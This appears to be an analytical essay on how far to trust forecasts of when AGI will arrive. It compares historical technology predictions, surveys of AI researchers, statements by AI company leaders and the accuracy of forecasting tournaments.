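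| Date | Speaker | View of usable atomic energy | Years before the first reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Rutherford | Not at all promising at present | 29 |
| 1915 | Frederick Soddy | The energy is there, but nobody yet knows how to release it | 27 |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky | Inevitable, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century | 20 |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane | It will come, but after travel to the moon | 18 |
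| 1933 | Rutherford | Moonshine, with present means | 9 |
| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence | Uncertain, but "purely a matter of marksmanship" | 9 |
| 1935 | Joliot-Curie | Explosive chain reactions will come | 7 |
| 1936 | Bohr | Looks more remote as knowledge grows | 7 |
| 1939 | H. C. Dickinson | Possible, but unattainable in practice | 4 |

Some scientists were hopeful and others doubtful throughout the period, and their remarks didn't become more hopeful as the first reactor approached. Arthur Eddington became less hopeful. In 1920 he wondered whether people would one day release the energy inside atoms, but by 1935 he was calling its practical use a dream for idle moments. On this evidence, the likelihood ratio for an eminent physicist's doubt was somewhere near 1 until the discovery of fission. However, the sample is small and covers only famous people and a technology that did arrive.

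Larger studies start from a list of forecasts and count how many came true. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge the list, and the panel rated fewer than half as good predictions that had come true in time. In computing and communications the figure was about 80%, a respectable record. But these figures show only how often innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely arrived. A list of innovations they expected not to arrive would also be needed to test how well they could tell which would arrive and which would not.

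Insiders have also expected technologies much too soon, as some early AI researchers did with human-level machines. Fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, is the standard example. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston described the energy that turning hydrogen into helium would release. Rutherford and two colleagues fused heavy hydrogen in the laboratory in 1934, though the experiment used far more energy than it released. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. He had better grounds than Szilard had in 1933, because people knew from the hydrogen bomb that fusion could release enormous amounts of energy. Yet no fusion power station had been built by 1975, even though physicists had understood the reaction for decades. They had built a working fission reactor less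 than four years after the discovery of fission.

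## Surveys of AI researchers and the record of published AGI dates

Early AI researchers were as hopeful as the fusion physicists. Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later complained that the magazine had misquoted him. Sceptics repeat these remarks because the predictions were wrong, just as other people repeat Wilbur Wright's, so neither is a fair sample of expert predictions.

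### Ninety-five predictions and a misread spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common.

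The most common answer was about twenty years, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If forecasters say twenty years in 1960, in 1985 and again in 2010, their answer has no discrimination, like the die player's. But 34 is only a little over a third of the total, and Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence. They also tested the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

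Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, only one for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning roughly that the predictor offered an expert's judgement and no further argument. That column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of expert predictions in the paper, and both authors agreed that they had misread it. As a result, five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others.

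Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, and Grace published the result. Researchers working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. Half of that last group expected to wait more than 75 years. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. If the groups do differ, that may be because people who think AGI is close have a good reason to work on it, rather than because some groups know more.

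The correction doesn't affect the wide disagreement or the cluster around twenty years, because neither depends on who counts as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed and that these clustered in the same place as the rest. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed. A 1995 prediction that AI would come in 2045, for example, could not have been among them. Their general reason for distrusting experts is stronger. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the date of AGI has ever had that feedback.

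### Volunteered dates and survey answers

Published predictions come from people who wanted to publish one. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie instead polled 67 computer scientists who worked in or near the field, and their middle answer for machines with adult human intelligence was about fifty years. *Life* had printed Minsky's three to eight years only two years before. (Fifty years from Michie's poll was 2022, so his respondents were exactly right by the standard of the LessWrong contributor who thinks ChatGPT was AGI, and too hopeful by almost anyone else's.)

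Volunteers still give earlier dates. In an open forecasting survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that volunteers who expected such AI by 2030 predicted AI's progress during 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

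AI Impacts tries to survey people who wouldn't volunteer on their own. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that it found email addresses for about 20,000 authors at six leading AI venues and offered each of them $50, and that 15% of those it reached took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to seek out the survey. In *FAQ*, Grace compares respondents with non-respondents. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to reply, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

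Only about one in ten respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the median date mostly reflects the views of machine-learning researchers who work on other questions. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and calls them rough estimates, but she prefers them to the unstated guesses that policymakers would otherwise rely on.

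### How answers become a median date

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tests how much AI Impacts' gamma curves and averaging affect the date by reanalysing the 2023 data with different choices at each step.

The curve fitting can distort individual answers but hardly affects the combined forecast. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three points but usually misses the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

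Choosing how to combine the curves is harder. Averaging people's years doesn't work because a few enormous answers distort the mean. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing in 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, but this average barely changes when a low answer becomes much lower. If two people say 10% and 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average is still 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second, but it fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did. Adamczewski chose the median probability for each year, with very low confidence that it was an improvement.

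The wording of the questions has a much larger effect. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for years (when will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%?) and the other half for probabilities (what is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labour?). These are the median raw answers from 2023.

| Target | People who answered with a year | People who answered with probabilities |
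|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% chance in 20 years (2043) | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years (2063) |
| Full automation of labour | 50% chance in 70 years (2093) | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years (2073) |

AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the twenty-year gap between 2043 and 2063 comes almost entirely from how the question was worded. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects shift answers by ten to fifteen years when the definition is held fixed, which is too low for these raw answers. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might say expert opinion on the subject is undefined or unstable, rather than that the experts disagree.

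Anyone who wants to adopt AI researchers' date must therefore choose a question, and most people choose HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and the seventh gave both. He would rather pool the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from picking the date they like, but 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that contradict each other. It also hides a lot of disagreement, because a quarter of the pooled forecasts put the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

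### The gap between tasks and occupations

Earlier questions in the survey may cause much of the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour. AI Impacts asks respondents about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before asking about full automation, but does not do so before the HLMI question. Someone who has just tried to imagine a machine replacing a surgeon may well give a later date for every occupation than someone without that preparation would give for "every task".

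If this is the explanation, it doesn't show which date to prefer. Thinking about real jobs might correct a glib answer to an abstract question, or it might make people focus on the hardest cases. AI Impacts could test the effect by showing the same occupations to half of the HLMI group. The other difference is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This should make HLMI look somewhat closer, but respondents would have to think disruption very likely for this assumption to explain a gap of seven decades.

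The date for full automation is also fragile. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves gave for 2080 and 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near one. This split makes the median of the averaged curve unstable. Under AI Impacts' own method, that curve reaches 20% in 2051 but 80% only in 2843, so the median's drop from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey may reflect fewer changed minds than it seems to.

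### A vote on whether AGI exists

The LEAP experts' median of 2050, from April and May 2026, assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. The date with even odds overall is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between their 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 gives

2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 2057.5

so the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. That is the better part of a decade later than the year people will quote.

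The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute asked participants when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Both questions use deference a second time, to decide whether the event has happened. This has a practical advantage, because a vote produces an answer even when people would argue over whether a system meets a written definition. But forecasters must then predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology. If AI meets the panel's definition in 2040 but most panelists don't agree that it has until 2045, the correct forecast is 2045.

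In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question did not mention a date, so the result is not a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for one. The 76% would include someone who expected one new idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029, as well as someone who thought AGI impossible. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach, at a time when companies had only recently begun training models to reason at length before answering.

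### Why the median moved

AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in each of its surveys, so changes in the answers are more informative than any single answer. If a question's wording always makes estimates twenty years too late, comparing surveys removes that bias.

| Survey | Respondents | Median for HLMI | Years ahead | Median for full automation of labour | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
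| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | Late 2130s | About 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

A fourth survey, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published it in 2026, when the answers were already more than a year old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' view in its heading as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

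The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 looks like a real change in outlook. AI Impacts asked separate, randomly chosen groups about HLMI and full automation, and the expected wait fell by similar amounts, 37% for HLMI and 35% for full automation. Forecasts for most of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys also moved earlier. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts' more recent forecasts were still too slow, which suggests the researchers were right to move their dates earlier.

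The timing of the researchers' revisions is less flattering to them. Their median for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, despite the arrival of GPT-3 and AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. (*2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which gave a preliminary median of 2059, described the wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the surveys.) After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and drew public attention, the median moved by 13 years. People defer to researchers because they are supposed to see such things before the public does. GPT-4 was new evidence for everyone, but much of what surprised people about ChatGPT had been visible to specialists since 2020.

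Over a longer period, the median date has moved both later and earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013, so the big shift of 2023 only brought researchers back to the range an earlier group had given a decade before. That group was asked about an easier target, AI that could do most human professions, so the two dates aren't strictly comparable. The 2023 date of 2047 and LEAP's 2026 date of 2050 were each 24 years away when given, just inside the band that Armstrong and Sotala found in predictions going back to 1950.

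Sarma and colleagues are reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they describe as independent methods, have all moved towards earlier dates. The methods work differently, but the people using them read the same news and try the same chatbots. ChatGPT would probably have impressed nearly all of them even if AGI were fifty years away. The shift is some evidence for a nearer date, because systems as good as ChatGPT are more likely when AGI is close, but the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

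The AI Impacts surveys also can't show who changed their mind, since each one draws a new sample, and in 2023 the pool grew from two publication venues to six. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but some individual forecasts changed much more. Although all the participants had watched the same technology over those nine months, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level.

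A revised forecast is easier to judge when the forecaster names the evidence behind it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates in November because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put even odds on this happening before 2029. METR would not be surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so readers can work out how much of the revision to keep if the estimate turns out to be too high. LEAP's experts gave their median of 2050 about six months before this revision.

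## Trusting the leaders of AI companies

The heads of the leading AI companies give much earlier dates for AGI than most of the researchers AI Impacts has surveyed. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years. A month earlier Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters that he personally believed his company had already reached it. Both men can see things that outsiders can't, but they also run businesses that do better when people think AGI is close.

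### Dates and definitions in 2026

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) ("From 'three to five years' to 'two to three years', Hassabis predicts AGI will arrive sooner"). InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he thinks such a system, unlike today's models, would reason consistently and have original ideas. He has also proposed a test, which Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* calls the Einstein Test. He has said elsewhere that to pass, a system that had learnt only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

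Brockman's standard is much looser. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI more firmly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and outsiders could at least try to check whether a system meets that definition.

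Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less consistent, so a forecast that defers to him depends on which of his statements it uses. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied that nobody was anywhere close, and Altman explained that he had meant it spiritually, according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year") reports that he said in a later podcast that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6 was approaching the threshold. Days before Brockman's briefing, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes's *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026).

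Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, could be as little as one to two years away, though it might take considerably longer. He was describing how soon it could arrive and did not give a median estimate.

### What insiders can see

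Staff at an AI company use its models before anyone else does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its employees had about seven months' head start. Delays can lengthen that head start. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. If a company had AGI in testing today, its staff could know for months before the public did. But access to a model in testing now does little to help staff predict whether AGI will come in 2035 or 2060.

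Executives also know how much computing power they have ordered. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, and sites of that size take years to plan, finance and build. Leaders can therefore predict the scale of their training runs perhaps two or three years ahead. Much of this information is public, which reduces their advantage over outsiders. OpenAI announced the Stargate project in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images and permits.

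Internal measurements are harder for outsiders to get. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company that can do this has good private evidence about its next model and some evidence about the one after. It still has to guess which jobs a model with a given loss could do, and OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

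So private knowledge should help most with dates in the next three years or so, and hardly at all in telling whether AGI is fifteen or fifty years away. Even within that range it can mislead. Altman misjudged two short-term questions on which few people had better information. He told the podcast that in early 2025 OpenAI worried its revenue wouldn't keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it branched out into consumer products and media. Revenue then grew so steeply that he now finds the worry absurd, according to 龙. In 2023 he had made the opposite mistake, expecting GPT-4 to upend the software industry at once. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) ("Altman's latest interview") reports that he now says everyone was too optimistic about the timing.

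### How the stated wait has changed

Some leaders have given dates for long enough that one can check whether the wait shrinks as time passes.

| Speaker | When | Stated wait | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Even odds within 17 years | 2028 |
| Shane Legg | October 2023 | Even odds within 5 years | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Demis Hassabis | June 2026 | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 |
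| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | Probably next year, within two years | 2025 to 2026 |
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | By the end of this year or next | 2026 to 2027 |

Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, first gave his date in a question-and-answer post on LessWrong and repeated it to Patel twelve years later, after ChatGPT had come out. He may have foreseen roughly that much progress, or he may have been attached to the number. Either way, he risked being proved wrong, because people will be able to see in 2029 whether AGI has arrived.

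Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI smarter than any human was a year or two away, and he said the same in 2026. Predictions of fusion power have also been repeatedly pushed back, though over longer periods. A listener learns very little each time such a prediction is repeated.

Between June and October 2026, the midpoint of Hassabis's estimated range for the time left until AGI fell from four years to two and a half. Four months of that 18-month drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 14 to a change of mind. He told Patel in 2024 that he and his colleagues had thought of DeepMind as a twenty-year project when they started it in 2010, and that it was on track. That plan put AGI in 2030, only a year or two later than his October estimate. It isn't clear what changed his mind, and Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*,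 calls the technical reason an open question.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved his forecast both later and earlier. According to Voss, he changed it from 2027 to 2034 in January because AI was developing somewhat more slowly than the scenario had projected, though Voss gives 2034 as the date for AGI in one sentence and for superintelligence in another. By late November Kokotajlo was back at 2027, at least for superintelligence. He clearly responds to evidence, and he and his colleagues publish much of it. However, someone who deferred to him in February would have adopted a date seven years later than someone who deferred to him in November.

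### Money, selection and secrets

Predicting that AGI is near helps with raising money and hiring. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis based his new date partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and in February it had reported more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of molecules binding to proteins. Such a gain in accuracy would be a big advance in chemistry, but it's weak evidence about a system with every human cognitive ability.

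An incentive makes a statement less informative without making it false. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's leader would predict AGI within three years 90% of the time if the prediction were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the prediction raises a 20% chance of AGI within three years to 27%. If the same leader went against the incentive and said that AGI would take longer, the ratio would be 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the chance would fall to 6%, a much larger change in the odds.

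Answers that go against the speaker's own interests are rare. Nadella had a reason to deny that AGI had arrived, even though Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, because for years the contract between the two companies would have cut back Microsoft's rights once it did. Geoffrey Hinton is a better example. He helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and in May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon settled on 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

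Leaders also have reasons to play AGI down. Altman said in December 2024 that it would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", which Heath took as an attempt to lower expectations. It suits OpenAI for investors to believe that AGI is close and for regulators to believe that it will change little. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that wrong regulation is worse than none and that hasty laws would almost certainly be wrong. But if he only wanted to keep legislators away, he would presumably have predicted a later year for AGI.

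Most of an AI company's staff could expect AGI soon because people who expect it are more likely to join, even if nobody there has private knowledge. If 100 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within five years, and those 100 are ten times as likely as the others to join a company trying to build it, believers will make up (100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 900), or about 53%, of the company's staff, even though they are only 10% of the field. To separate this effect from inside knowledge, we would want to know what employees believed before they joined and whether they changed their minds afterwards.

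Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the best-known complaint about secret reasons in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within twenty years and that many of its reasons had to stay secret, because publishing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove. Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation, though she admitted that her evidence was only suggestive. She also argued that short timelines attract funding, as they had during the AI boom of the 1980s.

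Her point about evidence is right, because an organisation with no good reasons could make the same three claims. Her suspicion of deceit is harder to support, because Szilard's secret reasons in 1939 were good ones. The twenty years in her example also end in 2039, a date that looks much more reasonable after AI's progress since 2019 than it did then. Companies can partly solve the problem by letting outsiders inspect what they won't publish, which is why METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is better evidence than an Anthropic executive's word.

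### What sceptics have at stake

Many prominent sceptics work on rival approaches. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world, because he thinks language models are a dead end. François Chollet has started his own laboratory. If language models led to AGI by 2028, all three would be proved wrong about something they have argued in public for years, and LeCun and Chollet might also lose their investors.

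Voss reports that Marcus describes claims of imminent AGI as marketing by people who are ignorant of the original definitions or "deliberately lowering the bar". This fairly describes some of what OpenAI said in September. Marcus also pointed out that Astra's record of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fit the existing trend. But a steady trend could still lead to AGI soon if it is steep enough, and in November Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above the earlier trend.

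Both sides can choose the measurements that suit them. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, using a software set-up adapted to the provider. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, measured 62.7% with the standard set-up. Both figures could be correct, since the set-ups differed.

Tim Dettmers, who works on making AI hardware more efficient, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. One of his reasons is that the efficiency of Nvidia's chips is improving more slowly. The Hopper generation tripled its predecessor's performance for 1.7 times the power, while the next generation, Blackwell, delivered 2.5 times Hopper's performance for another 1.7-fold increase in power. Performance per watt therefore rose by about 76% and then by 47%. Dettmers has a stake too, since efficiency research matters more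 if chips stop improving, but outsiders can check more of his argument because his figures are public and his deadline is close.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

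The two accounts may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without extra effort, and AI might be supplying just enough effort to keep the index rising at its old rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without causing any speed-up. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. Outsiders can't settle this, because the index is internal.

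The October report probably deserves more weight than the interview because it included numbers and made the company look slower than its rivals. But it also reassures people who fear runaway AI, so it partly served the company's interests. Hassabis shortened his AGI timeline in the same month.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge a subject directly can choose between experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

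The first kind of evidence is the arguments the experts give. Novices often can't assess the premises, but they may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no reply. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth performance may only reflect practice in debating. For AGI dates, this evidence comes mainly from forecasters. Kokotajlo publishes his models and has debated Ege Erdil in public, whereas company leaders mostly give their dates in interviews, with few reasons and nobody to argue the other side.

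Agreement among other experts is the second kind, and Goldman showed that head counts can be worthless. Suppose one expert has said that AGI is near. A second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees, given that the first said so and AGI is near) / P(second agrees, given that the first said so and AGI is far)

If the second person would repeat the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example was a guru with devoted followers. AI leaders aren't devoted to one another, but they share a lot of history. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind together, and Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI, where Amodei and Kokotajlo both worked. Five predictions from this group that AGI is near are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker than five independent predictions.

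The third consideration is credentials, along with other experts' judgements about who is competent. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, which shows that he is very good at building AI but not whether he can predict when AGI will arrive. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same body of work, yet they disagree about how far language models can go. No institution certifies people in predicting when inventions will arrive. Superforecasters come closest to having such a credential, but they earned their title mostly by forecasting geopolitics.

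The fourth kind of evidence is experts' interests and biases. It is most useful when one expert has a stake and the other doesn't, but nearly all the famous experts on AGI timelines have one. The thousands of ordinary researchers who answer surveys have less to gain from any particular date, although they know less about unreleased models.

Goldman thought that the last kind, track records, might be a novice's best evidence. Novices can't follow an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but on the day they can see whether it happens. Among the AGI dates in the table, only the one Musk gave in April 2024 has fully passed. Most people would say that his prediction failed, though by Brockman's standard it was off by a few months. The other leaders' dates are still in the future, so for now a novice can judge those leaders only by their predictions about smaller milestones.

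## How expert forecasts of AI progress have turned out against simple trend lines

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but enough predictions about test scores, company revenues and the solution of famous mathematics problems can now be checked to compare experts with simple trend lines. Most experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests. A smaller number of well-known people overestimated AI, expecting it to have replaced workers by now.

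### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in a tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers' report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, appeared in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

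| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The results surprised both groups, superforecasters much more than experts. Multiplying the probabilities in each column favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this considerably overstates the evidence because the four results aren't independent. A single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses.

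Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the climate questions suggest why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists seem to have expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

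The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. A question that resolves in 2030 may be more informative about AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

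### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress over the year. Most of the 421 respondents came through X and the site's newsletter. They were an unusual group, in that half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results.

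| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
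| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Its largest error on any of the benchmarks was on Cybench. A few dozen people wrote down their reasons, and Epoch AI guesses from these that many of them hadn't extrapolated earlier scores and had instead reasoned that the test sounded hard. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

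The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the respondents were probably more bullish about AI than nearly anyone else. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

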